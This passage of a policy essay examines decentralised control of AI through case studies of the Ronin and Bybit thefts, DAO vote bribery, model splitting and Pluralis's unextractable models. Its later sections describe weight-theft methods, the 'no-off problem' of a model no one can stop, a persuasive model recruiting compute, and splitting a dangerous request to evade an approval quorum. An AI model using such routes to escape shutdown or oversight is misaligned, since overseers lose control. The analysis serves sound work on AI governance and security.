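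Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the Axie DAO ran another. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions by token vote and carries them out with programs on a blockchain. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users and asked the DAO to help it process free transactions. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

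Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's later account, says the attackers deceived one employee and used that person's access to reach the company's validators. The old permission then gave them the DAO's signature. On 23 March 2022 they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, in two transactions. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* puts the total at roughly $625 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

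If nine unconnected organisations had run the validators, and thieves had a 5% chance of breaking into each, the chance of collecting five signatures would have been about 0.003%. Since breaking into Sky Mavis was enough, the real chance was about 5%, or 1,500 times higher. Revoking the old permission would still have left a chance of about 1.1%, because thieves inside Sky Mavis would have needed just one of the five other validators.

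Sky Mavis named the small number of validators as the root cause and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually over 100. But extra validators help only if other people run them. If Sky Mavis had run 51 of 100, one break-in would still have let thieves approve withdrawals by majority vote. The company also raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped these thieves. However, any two validators could then block a withdrawal, and the company had originally chosen the lower threshold because validators kept falling behind.

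A quorum for AI could develop the same weakness gradually. Suppose chip licences need signatures from three of five states, and two of them let a third, larger state run their signing computers during a cyberattack. If nobody ends the arrangement, the larger state can issue licences alone, even though the official rule is still 3-of-5. Such permissions should expire automatically, and auditors should check who could produce each signature as well as who officially holds each key.

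Sky Mavis promised to reimburse its users, partly with money from a $150 million funding round, but nobody could similarly undo the release of a dangerous model once people had copied its weights.

### Bybit: three signers and one website

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys are stored offline. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that moving the money required three of six signatures. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}, to view each proposed transfer and submit their signatures.

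The thieves attacked the website. Safe found that they had compromised a developer's laptop and used it to enter Safe's cloud account, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). According to a timeline from the security firm Sygnia, summarised in Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, they were inside the account from 5 to 17 February 2025 and changed the website's code on 19 February. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) found that the new code targeted Bybit and left the website working normally for everyone else.

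On 21 February Bybit's staff began a routine transfer. The website showed them the correct details but sent their signing devices a different instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Three people signed it. The thieves then emptied the wallet of 401,347 ether within 13 Ethereum blocks, or less than three minutes. Five days later, the FBI warned in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) that the thieves had already converted some of the money and spread it across thousands of addresses.

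Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that the website's address and the transfer details had looked right, and that he hadn't checked the details on his signing device. Checking might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues show that such a device would have displayed data that was hard for a person to read, and Bybit had previously approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type. They still think a careful review could have prevented the theft.

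Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit's own systems, and Safe said that the investigation had found no flaw in the program that checks the signatures, DL News reported. Three authorised people had provided genuine signatures, which met the quorum. Ronin's weakness was that one company could produce most of the signatures, whereas Bybit's signers had separate keys but relied on the same website to show them what they were signing. Requiring all six signatures wouldn't have helped if all six people had trusted that website. If three signers had each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the switch, it would have got past all of them only one time in eight.

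### What people signing for an AI system need to see

A developer might ask several governments to approve a training run of a certain size on certain data. If they all read the plan on the developer's website, anyone who controls the website can show them one plan and have them sign another. Each government should compute the plan's hash with its own software and compare it with the other governments' hashes through a separate channel. The chips should refuse to run anything with a different hash. The flexHEG design comes close to this because each state is supposed to read and hash the firmware itself, though a state that trusted an ally's summary would lose that protection.

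People approving a model's release can't judge the model by looking at its weights, so they depend on test results. They need proof that the developer will release the same model that the testers examined. They also need tests from more than one laboratory, because five signers who rely on the same safety report can all make the same mistake.

Chip licences may be the worst case, because signers can learn nothing from the random numbers in Petrie's off-switch design and would have to rely on a list of approved chips. Thieves who altered a shared list could get genuine signatures for smuggled chips. Each signer should therefore keep its own copy and investigate any differences between copies.

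Rivas and colleagues also recommend limiting what signatures can authorise. Bybit needed its wallet only to send money, but the wallet could also run other programs' code, and the thieves used this ability to replace the wallet's own code. A wallet that could only send money wouldn't have allowed this. Similarly, the signatures that start an AI training run shouldn't also be able to change the rules for approving runs.

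They also suggest automatically checking each signed transaction against a fixed policy. For a model release, the signers could add a waiting period of a few days between signing and publication, so that anyone who noticed a problem could raise the alarm. In an emergency shutdown, though, a delay would be dangerous.

### Ten validators with one owner

On a network with anonymous members, it can be hard to find out whether one organisation controls several keys. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, interviewed seven people who run validators. One warned that "there could actually be one group running ten validators with different names", and saw no good way to find out. Another said that operators on Thorchain, a network that gives each validator one vote, openly run several validators.

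Validators with different owners may still depend on the same source of income. The foundation behind a network often holds many of its tokens and can delegate them to validators it wants to support. In the survey, 76% of respondents said support from a network's foundation or developers always or usually determined whether running a validator was profitable. One interviewee said validators were afraid to vote against whoever had delegated tokens to them. Another explained how someone with 2% of the tokens could have as much influence as someone with 20%, for example by delegating them to many validators that would not want to lose the income.

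The 76% figure is uncertain because the respondents volunteered and the sample was small compared with the 2,275 validators on 62 networks in Cosmos, the group of blockchains where most recruitment took place. But the answers show that some validators depend heavily on the organisations they might need to outvote.

When Lynham and Goodell asked what kept validators from colluding against a foundation, one interviewee answered "money". Taking over a network would destroy the value of its tokens, including the colluders' own. This would be a weak deterrent to someone trying to seize a powerful AI system, who might care little about token prices.

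### A bribe that costs almost nothing

Even truly independent voters can sell their votes, perhaps very cheaply. *Collusion-Proof Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Braun and Haeusle, 2023) considers a company that has cheated the DAO it works for. Token holders vote on whether to confiscate the company's deposit. If they let a guilty company keep its deposit, everyone's tokens lose value.

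Suppose 101 people each hold $1,000 in tokens, an acquittal would reduce the value by 10%, and the deposit is $2,000. The company offers $1 to anyone who votes to acquit, plus another $100 if that person's vote turns out to be decisive. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

| How the others vote | Payoff from voting to convict | Payoff from voting to acquit |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to convict without this voter | $0 | +$1 |
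| Enough to acquit without this voter | −$100 | −$99 |
| This voter decides the result | $0 | +$1 |

Voting to acquit pays $1 more in every case, so anyone who cares only about money will accept the bribe. If all 101 voters accept, no single vote is decisive, and the company pays $101 in bribes while the voters' tokens lose $10,100 in value.

Braun and Haeusle conclude that the bribes can cost almost nothing, since a cent would work as well as a dollar. The company also loses $200 in this example because its deposit is in the same tokens, but that is much less than the full $2,000.

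The company does need more money in reserve to make its offer believable. If exactly 51 people voted to acquit, each of their votes would be decisive and the company would owe 51 × $101 = $5,151. A program on the blockchain could hold this money and pay it out automatically, so voters wouldn't have to trust the company. Services for buying votes already exist.

The paper states that the result holds whatever majority the DAO requires, but it fails if the briber needs a unanimous vote. If all five members accept the bribe under a 5-of-5 rule, every vote is decisive and the briber owes each member full compensation. With a 4-of-5 rule, no vote would be decisive and the bribes would cost almost nothing. This is a reason to require unanimity for the most dangerous AI decisions, although a briber who wanted to block a decision would then have to buy only one vote.

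The model also leaves out conscience and agreements among voters. Five governments could talk and realise that accepting the offer would leave them all worse off. Thousands of anonymous token holders would find that harder. Braun and Haeusle think the cost of contacting so many people might protect a large network, but that protection seems doubtful if a briber can post the offer online.

The model may be too optimistic when applied to AI, because it assumes that a bad decision hurts the people who vote for it. If token holders approved the release of a dangerous AI system, most of the harm might fall on other people, and the price of their tokens could even rise.

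### Secret votes and random votes

Braun and Haeusle's first remedy is masked voting, which reveals the result but not how anyone voted. The company can no longer pay for individual votes, so it has to base its bribes on the result. They calculate that it must then fully compensate the holders of at least half the voting power. In the example this costs 51 × $100 = $5,100, which is more than the $2,000 deposit the company would otherwise lose.

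Masked voting gives little protection if a bad decision barely affects the token's price. It is also hard to do well. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that careless attempts to add secret ballots to token voting can expose voters' choices.

The other remedy is stochastic voting, which picks one vote at random to decide the result, with each person's chance of being picked proportional to the tokens they hold. Each voter's influence no longer depends on how the others vote, so the company has to promise every voter full compensation if their vote is picked. With 101 equal holders, this still costs only about $100, because only one vote is picked.

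Now suppose three people hold $30,000 each and eleven hold $1,000 each. Under majority voting, the company could bribe all fourteen for $14. Under stochastic voting, there is an 89% chance that one of the three large holders decides, and bribing that person would cost $3,000, more than the deposit. The remedy therefore depends on concentrated ownership, which is awkward for a system meant to spread control.

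Stochastic voting is also a bad way to approve dangerous AI projects. If a reckless member with 5% of the tokens proposed the same training run every week, the run would have a 64% chance of approval within 20 weeks, even if everyone else always voted no.

### Letting token holders govern an AI

Allen and colleagues, several of whom work for blockchain companies, conclude that AI developers have explored community governance but haven't meaningfully adopted it. In one experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, which involved Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. Another project, Inclusive.AI, used DAO voting methods to involve underserved groups.

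The survey suggests that a community could help choose the data for the later stages of training, the values a model should follow, and the tests it must pass before release. Engineers would keep making technical choices, such as the model's architecture. Decisions about testing would still require a lot of expertise, so a technically skilled minority might end up with most of the power.

Allen and colleagues list users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors and affected communities as possible voters, but don't settle who should vote or how much power each group should have. Voting by stake favours the rich, and counting the square root of each stake encourages Sybil attacks. Letting people delegate their votes increases participation but can give a few popular delegates a lot of power.

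Many DAOs also have a security council, a small group whose members can jointly overturn a vote if they suspect fraud. An AI project with such a council would have to protect it from the kinds of attack that defeated Ronin and Bybit.

Enforcement is also a problem, as it is on Bittensor, because a vote can't directly change a model on a company's servers. The survey raises the possibility of a developer putting down a deposit that it would lose unless it proved it had trained the model as the voters decided. Methods for proving this are far from ready for the largest models. If token holders had to judge whether the developer had complied, the developer could try to keep its deposit by offering them the cheap bribes that Braun and Haeusle describe.

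Unclear legal liability may also discourage adoption. If token holders approved a model that then caused serious harm, the victims might sue the developer, the people who signed the release or the token holders. A developer might not want to be liable for a decision it had opposed, and token holders might not vote if voting could make them liable.

Developers may be the largest obstacle. Allen and colleagues see little commercial reason for them to give up control unless regulators require it or it gives them a competitive advantage. Openness about their decisions could also help competitors. The survey adds that AI companies have tried to protect the public interest through unusual corporate structures, but these have proved vulnerable to pressure from powerful stakeholders who control the computing power the companies need. A model governed by token holders would need computing power too,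 so suppliers of computing power could pressure the project without buying votes.

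## A model whose weights no participant holds in full

Token holders can't enforce a vote about a model that runs on one company's servers. They would have more power if each held a different part of the model, because it couldn't run without them. DeepMind researchers tested a simple version of this idea in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which defines shared model governance as an arrangement in which every party has to consent each time anyone runs or trains the model.

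Cryptography can already prevent any one participant from holding all the weights of a small model. But Martic and colleagues put the computing overhead at more than 24 times for secure multiparty computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Either overhead would make training a large neural network impractical.

Their alternative, model splitting, gives each party some of the network's layers, the successive steps in which it processes data. In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs an image through her layer and sends Bob the intermediate results, called activations. Bob finishes the calculation, measures the error and sends back what Alice needs to correct her layer. This adds little overhead to ordinary training, and either party can stop it by refusing to take part.

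### What a missing layer is worth

Secret sharing reveals nothing to someone with too few pieces, but model splitting leaves Bob with most of a working model. He could fill Alice's layer with random numbers and retrain until the model worked again. Martic and colleagues measure the protection by how much training this takes with the most efficient method available, as a share of the training the original model needed. A share of 0 means no protection, and a share of 1 means that Bob might as well start from scratch.

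They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, wiped part of each network, usually one layer, and retrained it. The two image classifiers needed about 40% of the original training to recover full performance, and often much less to recover most of it. The game-playing agents were harder to repair because a damaged agent plays badly and has to gather useful experience again. Repairs became much easier when the group kept one agent's stored experience from before the damage.

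The size of the missing part mattered surprisingly little. The group built versions of one classifier that differed roughly tenfold in parameters and found no significant difference in how hard they were to repair.

The 40% figure is only an upper limit on how much retraining an attacker would need. Martic and colleagues tried four retraining methods and thought that much faster ones probably existed. They also note that an attacker might have old activations. Bob receives Alice's activations throughout training, so if he knew which images they came from, he could train a replacement layer to imitate hers directly.

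### Pieces that go out of date

Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, wants to split models among strangers who are paid for the use of their computers. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this works only if nobody can extract the finished model. Anyone who did could run it more cheaply in a data centre, and the people who had paid to train it would earn nothing.

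In Pluralis's setting, the network divides the model into consecutive stages of one or more layers. It keeps several copies of each stage on different computers, or nodes, and assigns nodes to stages at random. A participant with too few nodes to hold every stage at once can leave and rejoin under new names, saving a different stage each time. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, call this a piecewise Sybil attack. They defend against it by repeatedly changing the stages so that pieces saved at different times don't fit together. They presented the design at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 and posted it online in May 2026.

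Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix V, a grid of numbers, and the next begins by multiplying by a matrix U. With semicolons between the rows, let

V = [2 1; 1 1] and U = [1 0; 1 2], so VU = [3 2; 2 2]

The two stages pick a random matrix M that has an inverse, another matrix that undoes it:

M = [0 1; −1 0] and M⁻¹ = [0 −1; 1 0]

One stage replaces V with VM, and the other replaces U with M⁻¹U:

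VM = [−1 2; −1 1] and M⁻¹U = [−1 −2; 1 0]

Multiplying the new matrices gives [3 2; 2 2] again, because M and its inverse cancel. But a thief who saved the old V and later obtained the new second matrix would get

V × M⁻¹U = [−1 −4; 0 −2]

which is wrong.

In a language model with a billion parameters, M might have 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about four million entries. The stages make a change like this at every boundary, for example every 30 seconds, and then delete M. To connect a stage copied on Monday to its neighbour copied on Tuesday, a thief would need the product of all the matrices used at that boundary between the two copies, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

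### The chance of collecting every stage

Let p be the attacker's share of the nodes, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages, and T the number of time steps, with one change of matrices per step. In any one step, the attacker has a chance of about pR of holding a copy of a given stage. Without the changing matrices, it can collect stages at any time during the T steps, so its chance of getting all of them is approximately

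(pRT)^S

With the matrices, stages have to come from nearly the same time. A participant learns the newest matrix when it is made and can use it to bridge a gap of one step, so Long and colleagues allow the attacker three consecutive steps to collect everything. There are T − 2 such periods, which gives

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Take an attacker with ten of the thousand nodes in a pool, so p = 0.01. The network has eight stages with three copies of each, so it uses 24 nodes at a time. After a million steps, or almost a year at 30 seconds each, the approximation for the unprotected network is 30,000⁸. A probability can't exceed 1, so the approximation broke down long before then. The exact formula gives the attacker a 67% chance after only 100 steps, which is 50 minutes. For the protected network, the approximation is

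1,000,000 × 0.09⁸ ≈ 0.0043

or about 0.4%. The exact formula gives 0.3%.

That is a huge improvement, but it depends heavily on the attacker's share of the nodes. Doubling that share from 1% to 2% raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.3% to 44%. An attacker with 10% would probably succeed within an hour. By Long and colleagues' own formula, security therefore requires far more than the honest majority they assume.

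The low figure also depends on the type of network. Modern language models have skip connections, shortcuts that carry data around a layer's main calculations. These link the two ends of each stage, so the attacker must take both from the same time. Without skip connections, the attacker could match the boundaries one at a time and, in this example, would almost certainly succeed.

Both formulas assume that the network reassigns nodes at every step. Long and colleagues instead propose leaving nodes where they are, making newcomers wait two steps and giving preference to those who have waited longest. An attacker who relied on rejoining would then do worse than the formula suggests.

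### Tests on small models

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two language models, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With the 16-bit numbers that operators often use to save memory, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. They solved this by keeping a more precise copy on disk, applying the changes to that copy, and reloading a rounded version.

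At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover only three and a half days. But the paper's error analysis suggests that a million changes to the precise copy, about a year's worth, would cause a relative error of at most about one part in 10,000, so that much use should be safe.

The group estimated that changing the billion-parameter model every 30 seconds would add 3% to the response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use. Protecting a model during training added less overhead. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, trained just as well with the changes as without them, and training took 1.6% more time and less than 1% more memory. These results are for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect data without stretching it. Matrices that stretched the data slightly made repairs a little harder for a thief, but stronger stretching damaged the training.

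To simulate a theft, Long and colleagues built a billion-parameter Llama model from layers with mismatched matrices. Its perplexity was over 60,000, about as bad as that of a model with random weights. They then trained it on ordinary web text until its perplexity fell to 20. This took at least 60% of the text tokens (word fragments, not blockchain tokens) needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80% as much training as starting from scratch.

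### Whether the 60% would hold for a large model

Nobody has published this test on a model close to the size of the leading ones. The thief's savings shrank as the required quality rose, which gives some reason for optimism. Martic and colleagues found that size made little difference, but this is weaker support because they tested image classifiers with one missing part.

The test may also have made the thief's job unusually hard. Long and colleagues treated every layer as a separate stage, so no two neighbouring layers fitted together. A large model with 80 layers split evenly into eight stages would have only seven mismatched boundaries, and the ten layers within each stage would still fit together. I expect this would be easier to repair.

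A thief might also need less compute if they kept the stolen weights fixed and trained only the seven missing bridge matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the model. The 60% figure applies only to the repairs that Long and colleagues tried, so a better method could lower it without any change in the network.

Even if the percentage held, it would protect a model only from thieves who couldn't afford the repair. Long and colleagues think a repair costing more than 10% of the original training would very probably be beyond the means of an individual attacker or a coalition of participants. That is plausible for hobbyists, but 60% of a $100 million training run is $60 million, which a large company or a state could pay. If the company could afford the full run, the protection would only reduce its savings from stealing the model.

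### Coalitions, kept matrices and repeated questions

The main limit is that the changing matrices don't protect against a coalition that holds every stage at once. In the example, the owners of eight nodes, one from each stage, could combine their pieces into a complete working model without having to repair anything. Collusion might be hard to arrange among strangers, but a company that secretly ran all eight nodes wouldn't need to collude with anyone.

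This differs from a t-of-n quorum because which nodes take part matters, not just how many. Eight of the 24 active nodes are enough if they cover every stage, while 21 nodes that hold all the copies of seven stages still lack the eighth. But those 21 could train a replacement for the missing stage, as in the 2018 experiments, and the seven stages they hold would already work together.

The design also relies on participants to delete old matrices. A node knows every matrix used at its two boundaries for as long as it stays, and its owner could secretly save them. Four dishonest nodes that stayed at stages 2, 4, 6 and 8 would see the matrices for all seven boundaries. A fifth could then visit the other four stages over several months and use the saved matrices to make its pieces fit. Five nodes would therefore be enough to steal a finished model, despite the limit of three consecutive steps.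 The probability formula doesn't include this attack, and leaving nodes in the same place makes it easier.

Long and colleagues consider a thief who works out the bridge matrix from activations. If the same data passes through the network on Monday and Tuesday, the activations at a given boundary differ only by the matrices applied during that day. With enough of these activations, the thief can solve for the bridge matrix and needs almost no retraining. Long and colleagues call this impractical because the network handles different data each time. They add that the network could detect a participant who sent the same false activations twice.

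That answer seems too quick for a public service, where the thief could also be a paying customer. The thief could submit the same few pages of text on both days, perhaps with an unusual length that its own nodes would recognise. With three copies of each stage, it might have to submit the text several times before the text reached the right node. The requests would be genuine, so checking for false activations wouldn't reveal them. The network could refuse repeated text, which would annoy honest customers, or add noise to the activations, which could make the model's answers worse.

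### The no-off problem

A network that nobody can seize may also be impossible to stop. Long introduced this as the "no-off problem" in 2024 and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the approach. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as the remaining nodes hold at least one copy of every stage of the model.

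Suppose that nodes leave an eight-stage network at random and nobody replaces them. The number of copies then affects both how easily people can stop the model and how easily somebody can steal it:

| Copies of each stage | Model survives if half the nodes leave | Model survives if 90% leave | Attacker with 1% of the pool gets every stage within a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
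| 10 | 99% | 3% | Almost certain |
| 100 | Almost certain | 99.98% | Almost certain |

Extra copies protect the network from breakdowns, but they make the model harder to stop and, for an attacker with a fixed share of the pool, easier to steal. More stages have the opposite effect. With 16 stages and three copies of each, the model has only a 12% chance of surviving if half the nodes leave, and theft by an attacker with 1% of the pool becomes extremely unlikely. But each request also has to cross more internet connections, which slows the model down.

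A blocking coalition could be quite small if it were organised. The owners of all three copies of one stage could stop the model by leaving together. The remaining participants could then restore that stage if somebody had saved its weights, or they might retrain it. But the owners would first have to find each other on a network designed to hide who holds what.

People would have financial reasons to keep the model running. Long points out that shutting it down would require participants to give up their income and newcomers to turn down the chance to earn it. If half the nodes left because the model seemed dangerous, the rest could earn more by serving the same customers, which would attract replacements. A sufficiently persuasive model might also recruit people to add computers, and Long notes that it wouldn't need to be self-aware to do this.

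Outsiders might be able to sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting false results. Long suggests this as an emergency measure for networks that check only a sample of the work and confiscate the deposits of anyone they catch. Someone willing to lose enough deposits could ruin the model. If the network could check all the work with little computation, it would be protected from vandals, but this emergency measure would also fail, and physically cutting communications might be the only option left. Sabotaging training also can't stop a finished model from answering questions.

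*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the policy problems these methods raise, compares such a network with an open-weight model. Running an open-weight model for large numbers of people still takes expensive chips, usually in a few large data centres that a government can find. A true peer-to-peer network might have no such data centres. Ansari adds that governments could have trouble noticing the training, because the computers can communicate rarely enough to disguise what they are doing. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

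Long nevertheless argues that collective training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. The training data and methods would be public, no single company or country would control the model, and no participant could remove the model's safeguards and release a dangerous version. Developers would also have less reason to race, because cooperating would give them a better model than competing.

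The last claim depends on the network attracting more computing power than any company. Long cites Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power draw of the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin miners can work almost independently, whereas computers training one model have to exchange data constantly. If the network had less computing power than the leading companies, it would be one more competitor in the race.

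The claim about openness is also weaker for a model with changing matrices. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. Publishing the training data is no substitute for inspecting the trained model, since a model can learn behaviour that nobody intended. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. However, this group couldn't disable the model itself, so it would have to persuade enough node owners to act.

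### Who could stop Pluralis's own models

Pluralis has trained models over the internet, but it kept enough control to stop the training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed nodes, mostly with consumer graphics chips, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion text tokens over 40 days. The system was 63% as productive as a data centre with H100 chips and the same computing power. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a run almost 4,000 times larger.

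The model had seven stages. Pluralis alone ran the first and last, so no group of outside contributors could collect the whole model. In the other five, only Pluralis's nodes averaged the weights from different copies, and they also saved the stages to cloud storage. Pluralis had access to every stage and could have assembled the full model at any time, although Avraham and colleagues write in the report's abstract that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Elsewhere in the report, they write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". At one point during the run, Pluralis's public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power.

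Pluralis also ran the only service that could admit new nodes. It gave each node a short-lived signed credential, and other nodes refused to work with any node that lacked one. The credentials worked much like operating licences, and Pluralis held the signing key. Pluralis could remove a participant by not renewing its credential, and it could have stopped the whole run by switching off the first stage.

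The changing matrices don't seem to have been part of the run. Avraham and colleagues present them as an extension, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* doesn't list them among the system's research foundations. Adding them would also have required a different training method. The run used AdamW, a common method for updating weights, which keeps a running average of squared corrections. Squaring loses the plus and minus signs, so the network can't convert this record when it changes the matrices. Long and colleagues used Muon, which avoids the problem.

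Pluralis says it wants a system that needs no central coordinator. In September 2026, while training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens, it tested one step towards this by having nodes send activations directly to each other instead of through central computers. If Pluralis also gives up the first and last stages, the saved copies and the admission service, it will no longer be able to take the whole model or switch it off by itself. Somebody would have to decide in advance who could stop the model, and give them a way to do so that node owners couldn't ignore.

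## A plan to secret-share the part of an AI that directs its reasoning

Pluralis splits a whole model among many computers. In 2026 Ben Goertzel, who leads the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, proposed protecting a much smaller part, the component that chooses the next reasoning step. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* describes a plan for Hyperon, SingularityNET's AI framework, running on ASI:Chain, a blockchain his team is building. Most of Hyperon's reasoning would run normally, but this component would exist only as secret shares on many nodes. The nodes would evaluate it by secure multiparty computation and reveal only the chosen step. Goertzel calls this "cryptographic laterality".

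Goertzel's worry is that someone could copy part of an open AI network, train away its beneficial goals and run a harmful version alone.

Goertzel wants to protect the controller that directs Hyperon's logic engine. At any moment the engine could take an enormous number of valid steps, most of them useless. When asked whether a drug suits a patient, for example, it could look up the drug's chemistry, compare similar patients or follow thousands of irrelevant facts. The controller learns which steps are useful from records of earlier reasoning. Goertzel expects a controller that has learned from biology, finance and many other fields to be much better than one trained on a single field, so a thief with only a fragment of the network would lose much of the controller's ability. He has published no experiment that tests this.

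### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Suppose three nodes have private scores of 12, 30 and 25 for a proposed step and want to reveal only the total. Each node splits its score into three random pieces that add up to the score, dropping all but the last two digits of any sum. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other nodes.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
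| Node A | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| Node B | 17 | 60 | 53 | 30 |
| Node C | 92 | 70 | 63 | 25 |
| Sum | 54 | 11 | 2 | 67 |

Each node adds up its own column and announces the result. The three results give 54 + 11 + 2 = 67, the correct total, and no node has seen another's score. The method hides everything except what nodes can work out from the total and their own scores, so if A and B collude, they can subtract their scores from 67 and learn C's.

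Once the nodes hold the pieces, they can add without any further messages. Multiplication is harder. If two secret numbers x and y are each in three pieces, their product contains nine smaller products, and six of those combine pieces on different nodes. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, describe the usual solution. The nodes start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They reveal only the differences x − a and y − b, then calculate

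xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

With x = 6, y = 7, a = 2 and b = 4, this gives 8 + 16 + 6 + 12 = 42. The random numbers hide x and y, so the nodes need new ones for every multiplication. The nodes also have to exchange messages each time, and a multiplication that uses the result of an earlier one has to wait for it. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications, in many successive layers.

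### The price of hiding a model

According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first system of this kind tested on a 7-billion-parameter language model needed about five minutes per token with three parties. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take three and a half days. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, processed 64 tokens of text with a model of the same size in 8.9 seconds, but each run used up 134 gigabytes of random keys prepared in advance. They also treated the model's weights as public and hid only the user's text, whereas Goertzel needs to hide the controller.

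Zhang and colleagues' system is closer to what he has in mind. It includes a router, a small secret-shared network that reads a request and chooses which of three language models should answer it. They ran the router and the models between two servers:

| Component | Parameters | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | About 4 million | 4.17 seconds | 1.86 GB |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 69.71 seconds | 58.50 GB |
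| BERT-large | 340 million | 199.78 seconds | 156.31 GB |

These figures support Goertzel's choice to protect only a thin layer. The router was 48 times faster than BERT-large, which is itself tiny by current standards. But a chain of reasoning with 1,000 protected steps would still take 70 minutes and move almost two terabytes of data.

An open network would also be slower than this test, in which the two servers were next to each other, had a fast connection and followed the rules. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) consider long-distance connections more realistic in *Beyond Latency*, because servers in one building under one provider may not be independent. They assume a round trip takes 70 milliseconds, so 100 successive exchanges would take at least seven seconds. Sending the router's data over a 100-megabit home connection could take two and a half minutes per decision.

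Stronger security slows computation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the servers may try to learn the secret data but will follow the protocol, which is a strong assumption if strangers run them. *MOZAIK* (2026) tested a version that also protects against cheating, and found that it could be up to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation when a small neural network processed 10,000 samples.

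Trusted hardware would add much less overhead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites figures below 7%. But if every node kept the whole controller in a protected processor, the controller would be as exposed as Secret Network's master key was.

### How much a thief may take

Goertzel's goal is more precise than making theft difficult. Consider everything an attacker could copy or reconstruct with a given budget in a given time, including public code, stolen data and imitations of the controller. Score the best system the attacker could build from it on dangerous tasks. In simplified notation, the design succeeds if

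best stolen system < danger threshold < whole network

This definition is useful because it counts indirect ways of getting the capability. It also shows why making the whole network much better than any stolen part isn't enough. If the network scores 100, the danger threshold is 40 and the best stolen system scores 30, the network meets the definition. If the network improves to 1,000 and a thief can still get 30% of its ability, the stolen system scores 300, far above the threshold.

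Goertzel acknowledges in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that a stolen copy with a tenth of the network's general intelligence might be enough to help terrorists make a bioweapon. As the network improves, the share of its ability that a thief can take has to keep shrinking, and nobody yet knows how to measure that share or how much ability would make a copy dangerous.

### One dangerous request

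In Goertzel's scheme, the nodes whose knowledge a step needs must also authorise it. Suppose a laboratory asks for help in redesigning a virus to deliver a drug. The network would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A screening system classifies it as potentially catastrophic, the highest of four risk levels.
2. The network works out which knowledge the task needs, here biology, chemistry, security and ethics.
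3. It requires approval from enough reputable nodes in each field, along with independent validators and a governance quorum.
4. If they approve, the nodes evaluate the secret-shared controller together. It returns one narrow instruction, such as "ask the chemistry nodes for this fact", or refuses.
5. The laboratory's agent carries out that step normally and returns for the next one.

Goertzel doesn't give numbers. If each of the four fields had five eligible nodes and needed three approvals, the request would need 12 approvals from 20 nodes. Three biology nodes could then block the request alone, whereas an ordinary 12-of-20 rule would require nine refusals. That is a sensible safeguard when the biologists are the people most likely to recognise a weapon, but it lets a small group hold up legitimate medical research.

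The approvers need to read the request, but multiparty computation would normally hide it from them. They also can't personally review a thousand steps, so they would probably approve the whole request once and leave the rest to their computers. Because low-risk questions need little or no approval, a user could try to avoid the large quorum by splitting a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless.

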